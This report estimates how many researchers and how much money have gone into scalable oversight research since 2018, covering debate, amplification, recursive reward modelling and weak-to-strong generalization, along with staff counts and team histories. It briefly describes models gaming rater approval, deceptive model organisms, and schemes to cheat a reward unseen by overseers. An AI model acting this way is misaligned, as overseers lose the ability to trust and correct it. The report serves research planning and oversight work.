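# How much money and researcher time has gone into scalable oversight research

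## What is being counted, and the claim it is meant to test

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check unaided. OpenAI and DeepMind, two companies that build such systems, developed four of its best-known methods, three in 2018 and one in 2023. Nobody has published an official total of the researchers, grants and computing time the field has used since 2018, and any estimate depends heavily on what one counts.

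### The supervision problem

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the limits of ordinary supervision with an AI system that writes a million-line program a human reviewer has to approve. The reviewer cannot reliably tell whether the code does what the user intended or is safe to run. Questioning the system about its code does not solve this, because the reviewer cannot tell whether the answers are honest either.

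The same difficulty affects training. Companies turn raw language models into assistants partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's outputs and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. This works well when raters can tell good behaviour from bad, but otherwise it rewards whatever looks good to them.

The term "scalable oversight" first referred to a somewhat different problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used it for cases where people can judge an AI system's behavior but don't have time to do so often. Its example is an office-cleaning robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers but keep stray cellphones. The people in the office could say whether they had lost anything, but the robot cannot ask them about every object. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language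 Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gave the definition that most later work follows, which is the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than people at most of what a task requires. In that case, giving the supervisors more time might not help.

*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the wider field, keeps both meanings, and recent events suggest that a shortage of time may become a problem first. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) warn in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI-written code could overwhelm the people meant to check it well before any single piece is too hard for an expert to follow. According to them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code.

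### Four methods

Debate came first, in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, May 2018). Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins while the other loses. In the paper's example, the judge asks where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the one branch that two strong opponents chose to argue about, not the full tree of arguments about every destination.

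Debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A judge who can only check a proposed answer is limited to problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. If the claim holds and both debaters play perfectly, debate extends the same judge's reach to PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in board games of limited length. "AI Safety via Debate" reports only one experiment, a much simpler test in which the judge was an image classifier rather than a person. Two agents argued about the identity of a handwritten digit by revealing pixels to the classifier, and with six pixels shown its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

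In October, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person *H* splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to several copies of the current model *X*, and combines the answers. They call this team Amplify^H(*X*). The model then learns to predict the team's answers by itself, which makes the copies, and therefore the team, a little better in the next round. Christiano and colleagues tried it on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-coded algorithm in place of the person. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on correct answers. The main question is whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks, and they concede that the experiments gave no evidence on it.

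Leike, Krueger and colleagues set out recursive reward modelling in November 2018, in a research agenda called *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. A reward model learns from people's feedback to score behaviour, and an agent then trains to earn high scores. In the recursive version, agent *A*<sub>k−1</sub>, trained this way on a simpler task, helps the user evaluate agent *A*<sub>k</sub>. For example, a user training an agent to write fantasy novels would get help from agents that summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace the characters' development. Leike and colleagues assume that judging an outcome is easier than producing it, and they leave open whether small errors at one level grow at the next. They also describe the scheme as a form of amplification, so the two bodies of work overlap from the start.

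Weak-to-strong generalization arrived five years later, and it turns the problem around. Burns and colleagues left the supervisor weak and measured how far a strong model could surpass it. They trained a small model on correct answers, used its imperfect predictions as labels for a much larger model, and compared the result with the same large model trained on correct answers. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

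PGR = (strong model on weak labels − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong model on correct labels − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, and the strong model scores 75% when trained on the supervisor's labels and 90% when trained on correct ones, the PGR is one half. Burns and colleagues found a PGR of roughly one half on language tasks when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4. Adding a training term that encouraged confident predictions raised it to nearly 80%. Recovery was poor on the task closest to RLHF, predicting which answers people prefer. Burns and colleagues called their methods proofs of concept and did not recommend deploying them.

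### Where the field ends

Scalable oversight can be defined narrowly or broadly. On the narrow definition, work counts only if its main subject is debate, amplification, recursive reward modelling or weak-to-strong generalization. The broad definition adds AI-written critiques, AI feedback in training, the supervision of reasoning steps (grading each step of a solution as well as its final answer) and theory of oversight. Including weak-to-strong generalization in the narrow definition is a choice, since Burns and colleagues contrast it with scalable oversight, a term they use to mean improving human supervision. Later authors mostly ignore the contrast. For example, *The Oversight Game* (2025) discusses weak-to-strong generalization under the heading of scalable oversight.

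Current usage tends to be broad. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) includes AI feedback and the supervision of reasoning steps, along with amplification, in its account of the field. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) is a purely theoretical treatment of what human evaluators believe about an AI system's behaviour, and it counts under a broad definition but not a narrow one. Four other kinds of work are harder to classify.

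Only the broad definition includes AI feedback in post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. The standard example is Constitutional AI, in which a model judges outputs against written principles. AI feedback can replace human raters on tasks they would have found hard, but also on tasks they could have judged well, only more slowly. The broad definition therefore includes research on the technique but not its routine use in preparing the next product.

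Critique models, which write criticisms of another model's output for a human to read, are the hardest to classify. Bowman and colleagues group self-critique with amplification and recursive reward modelling, and a critic that helps a rater resembles the first step of Leike's recursive approach. The sensible rule is to classify each paper by its main subject. A paper counts as broad if it is about training a good critic, and as narrow if it uses critics to build a recursive scheme or sets them against each other in a debate.

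Both definitions exclude interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, even when its purpose is supervision. The exception is work whose main subject is one of the listed methods, such as a debate in which the judge can inspect the debaters' internals. Interpretability is a large field with its own aims, and most of it would exist if nobody had proposed scalable oversight. There is still a case for including it, since Leike and colleagues list interpreting an agent's internals among the ways an assistant might help the user.

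The count also excludes ordinary RLHF, because RLHF relies on raters who can judge the output, and the later definition covers only cases where they can't. The 2016 wording would include it, since Amodei and colleagues suggested training a model to predict the reward from a limited number of evaluations, which is roughly what the reward model in RLHF does.

These decisions change the totals far more than miscounting does. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It puts 31 of them, or 39%, under "enhancing human feedback", a category that includes RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong generalization, debate and amplification. The report gives the number of interpretability papers as 19 in one place and 17 in another, a difference of 2.5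 percentage points. If only six of the 31 feedback papers (a hypothetical number) had one of the four narrow methods as their main subject, counting only those would reduce the field's share from 39% to 7.5%.

Labels also influence behaviour. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the boundaries of a research field affect who counts as an expert and what the field prioritises, especially once funders adopt those boundaries. Researchers who apply to a scalable oversight programme have a reason to describe borderline work as scalable oversight, so counts that rely on self-description are probably too high.

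### Units

One full-time equivalent (FTE) is the work of one person employed full time, and a person-year is one FTE for one year. Four people who each spend half their time on debate research for eighteen months amount to two FTE and three person-years. The headcount would be four even if each spent only a tenth of their time on it.

Money can also be miscounted. A grant commitment is what a funder has promised, often over several years, while money spent is what the recipient has paid out. A three-year grant of $900,000, spent evenly, is a commitment of $900,000 on the day it is announced and $300,000 of spending a year later. Adding grants to the cost of researchers' time would count some money twice, because many grants pay for that time.

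Opportunity cost here means the value of the best alternative use of the same resources, less the value that the actual use produced. (Textbooks often stop before the subtraction.) Not all the resources could have gone elsewhere: a company might have moved its oversight researchers to product work, and a funder might have kept its money. The redirectable share is the part that could have gone to other safety work. As a rough formula:

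opportunity cost = *r* × *R* × (*a* − *u*)

*R* is total resources, *r* is the share that could be redirected, *a* is the value per unit in the best alternative use, and *u* is the value per unit in the actual use. The formula assumes that value per unit stays constant, which is tolerable for small shifts but doubtful for large ones. If *u* exceeds *a*, the cost is negative because the actual use was better than the alternative.

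### The claim

The strongest case against the field is that, since 2018, scarce safety researchers and a good deal of safety money have gone into methods that AI companies do not use. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier company running these protocols in production. On this view, the same people and money would have done more good in other safety work, some of which was plainly short of both. Delaney and colleagues found one company paper on model organisms of misalignment (models built to display deception or similar faults so that researchers can study them) and none on the risks of interacting AI systems.

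*Safetywashing* (2024), a paper on whether safety benchmarks measure safety, lists two further arguments under a heading that calls them "dubious", and also lists the arguments on the other side. One is that getting superhuman systems to do what people want is just late-stage capabilities work, so companies will have to do it anyway to sell their products. The other is that monitoring, anomaly detectors and AI lie detectors could substitute for scalable oversight by catching many of the failures it is supposed to prevent.

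The argument that companies will do the work anyway is hard to reconcile with the complaint that they do not use it. Delaney and colleagues warn that funders may waste money by duplicating company research, but they expect companies to favour techniques that produce benefits quickly, such as RLHF, over speculative ones such as debate. If they are right, an outside grant for debate duplicates very little. A critic can still say that debate was a poor investment, but that is a different complaint and needs its own evidence.

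Disuse is also weaker evidence than it appears. Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2022 that these techniques were often "both unnecessary and cumbersome" for the systems of the day, so a supporter would have expected few products to use them at that time. This explanation becomes less convincing as AI systems take over more of the work that people used to check. Research can also be valuable without being adopted if it shows early that a method fails, and that value belongs in *u* even if it is hard to measure.

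The claim that this research goes unused is most plausible under the narrow definition, but that definition also counts less money and researcher time. The broad definition raises the total by including AI feedback, for which the claim is much harder to sustain. Delaney and colleagues describe AI feedback as reasonably effective at keeping chatbots from giving offensive replies. A critic who combines the broad definition's total with the narrow definition's record of disuse gets a large opportunity cost that neither definition supports.

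## Field-wide counts of researchers and papers

Nobody keeps a register of the people who work on debate or weak-to-strong generalization, so estimates of their number start from counts of people working on AI safety as a whole. One method is to add up the staff of safety organisations. Another is to guess how many people work on each line of research. Both methods involve a lot of guesswork and their results differ widely, so it helps to compare them with the number of papers.

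### Adding up organisations

The staff count began as an online forum post in September 2022, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022). McAleese listed 21 organisations and research groups, estimated how many people at each worked full time on technical safety, and added a row for everyone else. He defined safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which excludes topics such as biased algorithms and self-driving cars. He counted engineers and analysts as researchers and measured staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs).

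He preferred to use an organisation's own page listing its researchers. His next choices, in order, were asking people who worked there, counting the names on its publications, and checking LinkedIn. For DeepMind, he counted each person named on papers that the company had tagged as safety work once, and for OpenAI, he sorted the publications by hand.

The rows add up to 277, which he rounds to 300. He gets his range of 99 to 558 by adding all the lower bounds and then all the upper bounds, which is only right if every guess errs in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the range would be roughly 200 to 375. The right range is probably somewhere between these two, because one mistaken idea of what counts as safety research would make many rows too high or too low together.

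The largest row, at 80 people with a range of 15 to 150, is for everyone else, including independent researchers, graduate students and people on training programmes. An earlier version of this figure drew on people who posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety posts. A commenter pointed out that most of the year's top authors there already worked at organisations on the list. McAleese then looked up six months of authors one by one and replaced the figure.

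McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) repeats the exercise with a list of 70 organisations. He said he based the numbers on team pages, LinkedIn and each organisation's output, and that the final figure was "an intuitive guess". This time he gives no ranges. The rows add up to 629 technical FTEs (the total printed under the table, 645, is wrong), and removing three organisations that had closed leaves 604. He estimates another 500 FTEs in non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy.

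The technical field appears to have doubled in three years, from about 300 to about 600, but this comparison is unreliable because the two lists differ in what they cover. The 2022 list has a row for everyone not listed separately, and the 2025 list does not. Without that row, the 2022 total is 197, and the field tripled. However, the 2025 list includes 18 groups and individuals that were already active by 2022, according to its own founding dates, but had no row in the earlier list. They account for about 120 FTEs, so some of the apparent growth comes from McAleese finding people who were already in the field.

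The growth was also mostly outside the three companies that matter most for scalable oversight. Between the two counts, DeepMind went from 20 to 30 FTEs, Anthropic from 15 to 40, and OpenAI from 20 to 15. Their total rose from 55 to 85, which accounts for 30 of the roughly 330 added FTEs. If oversight research depends mainly on company staff, it may not have doubled when the field did.

### What the commenters objected to

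Readers of the 2025 count raised two objections that affect any total since 2018, and they pull in opposite directions.

The first concerns team sizes in earlier years. To graph the field's growth, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* assumes that each organisation has had its present staff since it opened. Google DeepMind was founded in 2010 and has 30 safety FTEs in 2025, so the graph shows 30 for 2010 as well. One commenter who remembered 2015 thought at most 30 people worldwide were doing this kind of research then, while the graph shows about 50. McAleese agreed that the graph's figure was too high. He suggested it would be more realistic to assume that each organisation started with one FTE and grew steadily, which is close to what he did in 2022. He noted, though, that this would misjudge organisations that grow fast and then level off.

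The choice greatly affects the person-year total. An organisation that opened in 2018 and has 30 FTEs in 2025 has contributed 240 person-years over those eight years if its staff stayed constant, but 124 if it grew steadily from one FTE. The constant-size assumption also lowers the estimated growth rate, because it inflates the counts for the early years but not the last. The fitted curve rises 21% a year, whereas going from 300 to 600 in three years requires 26% a year.

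The other objection is that the current count is too low. A commenter noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years keep going up. His 2022 estimate for 2016 was fewer than 50 technical researchers, and his 2025 estimate for the same year was more than 100. The commenter thought this was because McAleese finds more people with each new edition who had already been working for years. If that pattern continues, the true number for 2025 is 50% to 100% higher than his figure, or roughly 900 to 1,200.

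McAleese replied that he had added organisations, but that assuming constant team sizes instead of growing ones had also raised the early figures. This weakens the commenter's calculation, because part of the upward revision comes from the changed assumption rather than from people who had been missed. The 18 late additions are a better guide. Even at their 2025 sizes, they would have raised the 2022 total by only about 43%, and some of their members were probably already counted in the row for everyone else. I think an undercount of a fifth to two fifths is more plausible than one of 50% to 100%.

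That last claim follows from the arithmetic, but it could be wrong if the companies are badly undercounted, as several commenters suspected.

One person thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, and another was surprised that the figures for Anthropic and DeepMind were so small. McAleese said he had counted teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability. He acknowledged that he might have missed recent growth and that many other staff might work on safety part of the time.

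### Where oversight sits in the count

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* has no category for scalable oversight. It mentions the subject once, as an example of "Misc technical AI safety research", alongside adversarial robustness and jailbreaks. That category includes 15 active organisations with a total of 190 FTEs.

The number of oversight researchers could exceed 190, because each organisation is assigned a single category, whatever its various teams do. All 30 of DeepMind's FTEs are counted under miscellaneous research, Anthropic's 40 under interpretability, OpenAI's 15 under the safety of language models, and the 50 at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) under evaluations. Anthropic has a team called Scalable Alignment and AISI has published research on debate, so some oversight researchers are counted outside the miscellaneous category. Most of the people in that category presumably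 work on something other than oversight.

The three companies and AISI have 135 FTEs in this count, or 22% of the field. That is a rougher but safer upper bound on oversight researchers at those four organisations, unless the count missed some of them. The real figure must be far lower, because the 135 FTEs also cover interpretability, evaluations and much else.

### Counting by research agenda

The annual surveys come closer to answering the question. Each edition lists the active research agendas in technical safety, with some of the researchers, some papers and usually an estimate of full-time equivalents (FTEs). The first edition covered 2023. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) updated it, and Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is the third.

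"Shallow" is a fair description, because the reviewers say they are not specialists in almost any of the subjects, spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and about two hours in 2025, and used only public information. For the 2025 edition, they collected more than 3,000 links, used language models to filter and sort them, and then went through the results by hand. They asked ten friends in the field to review the draft and fifty researchers to check the parts they knew best. Some mistakes still got through. One company complained that its entry gave nonexistent titles for three papers, although the links led to real work. The entry now has the right titles.

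The 2025 methods section explains in detail how the team found papers but gives no procedure for the FTE figures, which are best read as informed guesses about order of magnitude.

| Edition | Oversight entries with an FTE figure | Oversight entries without one | Post-training | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI Superalignment, "30?"; supervising AIs improving AIs, 2 | DeepMind; Anthropic with New York University | about 1,000 | "80?" |
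| 2024 | Automated alignment research, 10–50; weak-to-strong generalization, 10–50; supervising AIs improving AIs, 1–10 | DeepMind; Anthropic | 1,000+ | 100+ |
| 2025 | Weak-to-strong generalization, 2–20; supervising AIs improving AIs, 1–10; asymptotic guarantees, 5–10 | Debate; using existing models to align further ones | more than 500 | Reverse engineering, 100–200; sparse coding, 50–100 |

The label "Superalignment" refers to an OpenAI team that aimed to build an automated alignment researcher and then use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem. The 2024 entry on automated alignment research continues the same line of research. "Supervising AIs improving AIs" covers ways of tracking how models change as they train on the output of earlier models, but the surveys also list several debate papers under it. Asymptotic guarantees are proofs that a safety process such as debate would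 work given enough data, training time and model capacity. Sparse coding is a branch of interpretability that breaks a model's internal activity into separate, readable features.

In 2024, the top of the range for weak-to-strong generalization was half the minimum for interpretability and a twentieth of the minimum for post-training. In 2025, it was a tenth of the top of the range for reverse engineering alone.

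Any sum of the published ranges leaves out some of the people who most clearly belong in it. DeepMind and Anthropic have been two of the main centers of debate research, but neither the 2023 nor the 2024 edition gives a figure for their oversight work. The 2025 edition has an entry for debate that names people at DeepMind and AISI but gives no estimate.

The 2025 figures also depend on the definition. Weak-to-strong generalization and supervising AIs improving AIs together account for 3–30 FTEs. The broad definition also includes asymptotic guarantees, as theory of oversight, which brings the total to 8–40. Arb Research has a further entry of 50–150 FTEs for synthetic data, which it describes as using AI-written critiques and preferences, among other things, to improve alignment. This entry is larger than the other three combined, but only part of it fits the broad definition, which includes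 research on AI feedback but not ordinary data generation. Counting all of it would raise the broad total to 58–190.

### Did the field shrink after 2024?

The three 2024 entries total 21–110 FTEs. The two that recur in 2025 total 3–30 that year. Taken literally, these figures mean that scalable oversight lost between two thirds and nine tenths of its researchers in a year, while Arb Research itself estimated that the safety field as a whole was growing at around 20% a year.

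Most of that fall comes from a missing entry. Automated alignment research had 10–50 FTEs in 2024 but has no FTE figure of its own in 2025, which accounts for 50 of the 80 FTEs lost at the top of the range and 10 of the 18 lost at the bottom. The rest comes from weak-to-strong generalization, which fell from 10–50 FTEs to 2–20. The third entry has the same range and the same three names in both years, so the reviewers may have carried it over.

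The missing entry reflects a real change, since OpenAI's Superalignment team no longer exists and Arb Research finds no named successor. But the team's closure doesn't mean its members left the subject. Jan Leike, who led the 2018 paper on recursive reward modelling, is listed in 2024 under automated alignment research. In 2025 he is listed as head of Anthropic's Scalable Alignment team, under an entry on shaping a model during its initial training, which has no FTE figure of its own.

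The 2024 sum is too high, as Leike's case illustrates. The 2024 edition lists him under both automated alignment research and weak-to-strong generalization, so adding the two ranges probably counts him twice. The reviewers say they never meant their categories to be exclusive, and the same people and work can appear in several of them.

The effect can be large, as in interpretability. The 2025 edition has fourteen interpretability entries with FTE estimates, which total 384–934. Even the lower figure is 64% of the 604 people in McAleese's 2025 count of the entire field. Only 122 of those 604 are in organisations labelled as interpretability groups. Part of the gap comes from academics whom McAleese leaves out, but much of the rest must come from researchers who appear under three or four headings.

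The weak-to-strong entry changed in membership as well as size. In 2024 it listed eight people, at least four of them from DeepMind, and its papers included a DeepMind study of weak models judging debates between stronger ones. In 2025 it lists three people, only one of whom was there before. Rohin Shah of DeepMind was listed under both weak-to-strong and debate in 2024. In 2025 the only oversight entry that lists him is debate, which has no figure, so someone in his position would drop out of the total without changing jobs.

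The figure in the post-training column fell from "1,000+" to "more than 500" over the same period, but it is implausible that AI companies halved their post-training teams in 2025. If a guess can move that far without a real change in staffing, the fall from 10–50 to 2–20 is also weak evidence of a decline. The two ranges overlap, so a steady 15 people would fit both.

Weak-to-strong research may have contracted. OpenAI started it, the team responsible is gone, and the 2025 entry lists only four papers. But the surveys are not enough to show a collapse across scalable oversight as a whole. For the entries that appear in both years, the range fell from 11–60 to 3–30, and some of that decline may come from people who are now listed only under headings without numbers.

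### Papers as a cross-check

The surveys' reading lists can be used to measure oversight research without relying on guesses about staffing. The five oversight entries in 2024 list about 11 different papers and posts, and the five in 2025 list 24. The reviewers searched harder in 2025, and the whole collection grew from about 300 links to about 800, so oversight's share of the links is more informative than the count. That share fell from just under 4% to 3%.

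That is a modest decline, unlike the fall in the FTE ranges. The sample is also small enough that two or three papers more or fewer would change the result. Of the 24 items in 2025, eight have debate or weak-to-strong generalization in their titles. Those eight are about 1% of the collection, which is a rough estimate of the share that meets the narrow definition. If researchers were distributed in the same way as links, 3% of McAleese's 604 FTEs would be 18 people and 1% would be six. Both numbers are within the surveys' ranges.

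Repeats are common here too. One paper, which sketches how debate could support a formal argument that a system is safe, appears in the entries on debate, asymptotic guarantees and using existing models to align further ones. Half of the 12 items in that last entry also appear elsewhere among the five entries.

Delaney and colleagues' count of company papers gives different results because it covers only the three companies, which are among the best-funded AI developers in the world. Papers on improving human feedback averaged one a month across all three, but this was still the largest category, well ahead of interpretability. That is hard to reconcile with a staff count that puts all of Anthropic under interpretability, and it suggests that company oversight work is easily missed when each organisation gets one label.

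Paper counts also allow a rough estimate of staffing at the companies. If 39% of their safety papers concerned human feedback and staff were divided in the same proportion, about 21 of the 55 company FTEs in McAleese's 2022 count worked on feedback research, as did about 33 of the 85 in his 2025 count. These figures include work on RLHF, which both definitions exclude, so they are too high for the broad definition by that amount and much too high for the narrow one. With the hypothetical six narrow papers out of 80, the estimates would be about four and six FTEs.

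The assumption that papers track staff is the weak point. McAleese found that output on the Alignment Forum roughly follows Lotka's law, a rule of thumb about how unevenly authors publish:

*Y* = *C* ÷ *X*<sup>*n*</sup>

*Y* is the number of authors with *X* publications, *C* is the number with exactly one, and *n* was about 2.3 in his data. With 80 authors who posted once in six months, the formula predicts 16 who posted twice and six who posted three times. About seven in ten authors appear only once. Some of them worked full time on one long project, and others spent a few weeks helping a colleague. Counting unique authors, as he did for DeepMind and OpenAI in 2022, weights both groups equally and so tends to overstate FTEs.

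Other errors lead to undercounting. A theoretical post by one person and a team's year-long experiment each count as one item, which understates the labour in experimental work with human judges. Failed projects often produce no paper. Arb Research searched the research literature for titles and abstracts containing "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability", and followed about 120 known safety researchers. Both searches would probably miss an academic who studies debate between language models as a way to improve accuracy but never uses those terms.

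Company work is the largest gap in these counts. According to Arb Research, much of the safety work OpenAI publishes now appears in the long reports that accompany new models, which a paper count does not register as research on any particular method. Paper counts also omit work that companies keep private, so a team that moved from publishing papers to improving its company's own training would disappear from them even though its research was now in use.

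## The teams that have done the work

A bottom-up estimate of researcher time multiplies each team's size by its years of work and by the share of its time spent on debate, amplification, recursive reward modelling or weak-to-strong generalization, then adds the results. Few teams have published even one of these numbers. The teams were also small, and the same people often worked on several of them. Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the debate paper, was at OpenAI in 2018, then led a team at DeepMind, then became chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Jan Leike went from DeepMind to OpenAI to Anthropic. Adding up the members of every team would count both men three times, whereas an estimate in person-years counts each year of their work once.

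### OpenAI before Superalignment

OpenAI's safety team produced the first two methods within six months of each other in 2018. Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei wrote the debate paper, and Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei wrote the amplification paper. Of these four people, at least Amodei had plenty of other work. Research on debate continued at OpenAI until 2020, when Beth Barnes and Christiano published a progress report on experiments with human debaters.

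By then the group was breaking up. Irving had moved to DeepMind in 2019, Amodei left at the end of 2020 to start Anthropic, and Christiano left soon afterwards to start the Alignment Research Center. For 2018 to 2020, two to five FTEs a year seems a fair guess, or 6–15 person-years in total. The lower figure assumes two people working mostly on these methods, and the higher one adds engineers and assistants not named on either paper.

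Leike took over alignment at OpenAI in 2021. The only published figure for his team's size before Superalignment comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined it. In March 2023 he put OpenAI's scalable alignment team at about seven people, under 2% of the company's staff of about 400. He did not explain how he had counted, but he was arguing that far fewer people worked on the problem than outsiders assumed, so he had no reason to overstate the number.

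Six months earlier, McAleese had estimated OpenAI's technical safety staff at 20 FTEs. Both figures could be right, since Aschenbrenner counted one team and McAleese tried to count everyone at the company who worked on safety.

Even the seven did not spend all their time on the four methods. In those years OpenAI's alignment researchers trained a model to summarise whole books by summarising short passages and then summarising the summaries, which is close to amplification and counts as narrow work. They also trained models to criticise summaries, which counts only under the broad definition. Their best-known project, InstructGPT, was an early assistant trained with ordinary RLHF and counts under neither definition. If two to four of the seven did narrow work from the start of 2021 to the middle of 2023, they add 5–10 person-years, which brings OpenAI's total before Superalignment to 11–25.

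### Ought and the Alignment Research Center

Christiano and colleagues had left open whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks. Ought, a non-profit founded by Andreas Stuhlmüller, spent its first years trying to find out. Its researchers gave each participant a small piece of a problem, with little or no view of the rest, and studied whether the group could still reach a good answer. This is amplification without the machine learning, and it falls under the narrow definition.

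Ought seems to have had a small core of researchers. Six people wrote its 2020 paper on judging arguments one step at a time, seven wrote a 2023 paper on breaking science questions into steps, and only three people co-wrote both. Between the two papers, Ought put most of its effort into Elicit, a research assistant for people who read scientific papers, which became a separate company in 2023.

Ought put 11–26 person-years into scalable oversight research, based on four to seven FTEs in each of 2018 and 2019 and one to four in each of the next three years. The range is wide mainly because it is unclear how much of the work on Elicit to include. Ought built Elicit by dividing research tasks into steps that a language model could handle, so some of the product work could count as amplification, but a stricter count would treat it as software development rather than oversight research.

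The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is the clearest example of a team that seems to belong in the count but mostly falls outside it. Christiano, who had proposed amplification, founded it in 2021. Its first major problem was eliciting latent knowledge, or how to get a model to report what it knows when nobody can check the report. This is an oversight problem, but ARC did not use any of the four methods to study it. By 2023 its main project was "heuristic arguments", an attempt to explain the behaviour of neural networks mathematically. Some of this is theory of oversight and counts under the broad definition. Under the narrow one, ARC contributes between zero and two person-years.

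### New York University, and how to estimate a team from its papers

The Alignment Research Group at New York University (NYU), which Samuel Bowman led, ran some of the first experiments in which people judged debates about difficult texts. The group published no separate headcount for this work, but readers can estimate one from the author lists on its papers.

The group produced four papers, mainly about debate. Alicia Parrish was first author of two in 2022, which found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Julian Michael led a 2023 paper which found that longer debates did help. Samuel Arnesen led a 2024 paper that trained language models to debate. Fifteen people share the 24 author credits on the four papers, and eight of them worked on more than one.

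People who sign two or more papers on a subject were probably working on it for a substantial part of their time. Those who sign one may have helped for a few weeks. Counting each person once for every year in which they published gives:

| Year | Debate papers | Authors who appear more than once | Authors who appear only once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 2023 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2024 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
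| Author-years | | 12 | 7 |

The next step is to turn author-years into person-years. The low estimate gives each repeat author a quarter of a year and ignores everyone else:

12 × 0.25 = 3 person-years

The high estimate gives repeat authors half a year and the others a quarter:

12 × 0.5 + 7 × 0.25 = 7.75, or about 8 person-years

The fractions are guesses, but reasonable ones, because most of the authors were university students with several projects. Bowman also spent part of this period at Anthropic.

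The low estimate leaves out Arnesen because he appears as an author only once, even though he was first author on the 2024 paper and presumably did much of the work. The method also assigns work to the year of publication, although some of it must have started earlier. Harsh Trivedi, who co-wrote both of the 2022 papers, was a student at another university, so his time belongs in the count of oversight research but not in the team's headcount.

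### DeepMind

DeepMind, which became Google DeepMind in 2023, has worked on oversight longer than any other organisation still doing so. It said in a February 2025 hiring notice that its safety team dates from 2016. Leike and colleagues wrote the paper on recursive reward modelling there in 2018. No team size is public for the next few years, and little of the team's published work was about any of the four methods. An estimate of 0.5 to 2 FTEs a year from 2018 to 2021 gives 2–8 person-years.

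By May 2022, DeepMind had two safety teams. The Alignment Team tried many small projects, while the Scalable Alignment Team took on fewer, larger ones and applied the most promising ideas to the company's strongest models. The Scalable Alignment Team aimed to make capable systems do what people want even when it is hard for people to know what that is, which is nearly the definition of scalable oversight. It gave debate as an example of how to help human supervisors, but interpreted debate loosely as "agents should critique themselves". It was also hiring cognitive scientists with no machine learning experience to run experiments on human judgement.

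The team's name is a poor guide to how it spent its time. In March 2023, *DeepMind alignment team's strategy* listed three projects for Scalable Alignment, which Irving led at the time. One was Sparrow, a chatbot that learned from human ratings to follow rules and support its claims with evidence. The others were process-based feedback, which means supervising the steps of a model's reasoning, and red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make models misbehave. None of the three meets the narrow definition, though process-based feedback meets the broad one.

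Irving was still working on the theory of debate, though, with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras, and the three published a new version of debate later that year. Allowing one to four FTEs in each of 2022 and 2023 for this work and some unpublished experiments adds another 2–8 person-years.

The two teams then merged into the AGI Safety and Alignment Team. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, reported that the team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024. When a reader of the version on the forum LessWrong asked how many people that was, the reply there was that any number from 30 to 50 was defensible, depending on who counts as a member. That range excludes people who work on the safety of current products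 or on defending models against attacks.

Dividing by the growth rates gives the earlier sizes:

end of 2023: 30 ÷ 1.37 ≈ 22, to 50 ÷ 1.37 ≈ 36

end of 2022: 22 ÷ 1.39 ≈ 16, to 36 ÷ 1.39 ≈ 26

McAleese's figure of 20 FTEs for 2022 is well within the range for that year. His figure of 30 for 2025 is the lowest anyone on the team would have defended a year earlier, before it hired more people. The commenters who thought he had undercounted DeepMind were probably right.

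It is harder to say how much of the team works on oversight, partly because most members choose their own projects. According to Google DeepMind's 2025 notice, they have to persuade Rohin Shah that the work could reduce risk and find enough colleagues to join them. Shah and colleagues named "amplified oversight", the team's term for scalable oversight, as one of its three main bets, along with interpretability and the evaluation of dangerous capabilities. If the team was split equally between those three bets and all other work, a quarter of it worked on oversight. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) described seven research areas, including oversight, so an equal split would give oversight a seventh.

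For a team of 30 to 50, those shares come to about four to 12 people. Some of their work meets only the broad definition. In one project, they studied how AI assistance affects human fact-checkers. Raters did much better when shown evidence that an AI system had gathered, but they trusted the system too much when also shown its reasoning and confidence. In another project, called MONA, they reduced the need for a better overseer, without producing one, by training an agent to optimize only for the approval it receives for its next step. This removes the agent's incentive to cheat the reward through a long scheme, even one that the overseer would never notice.

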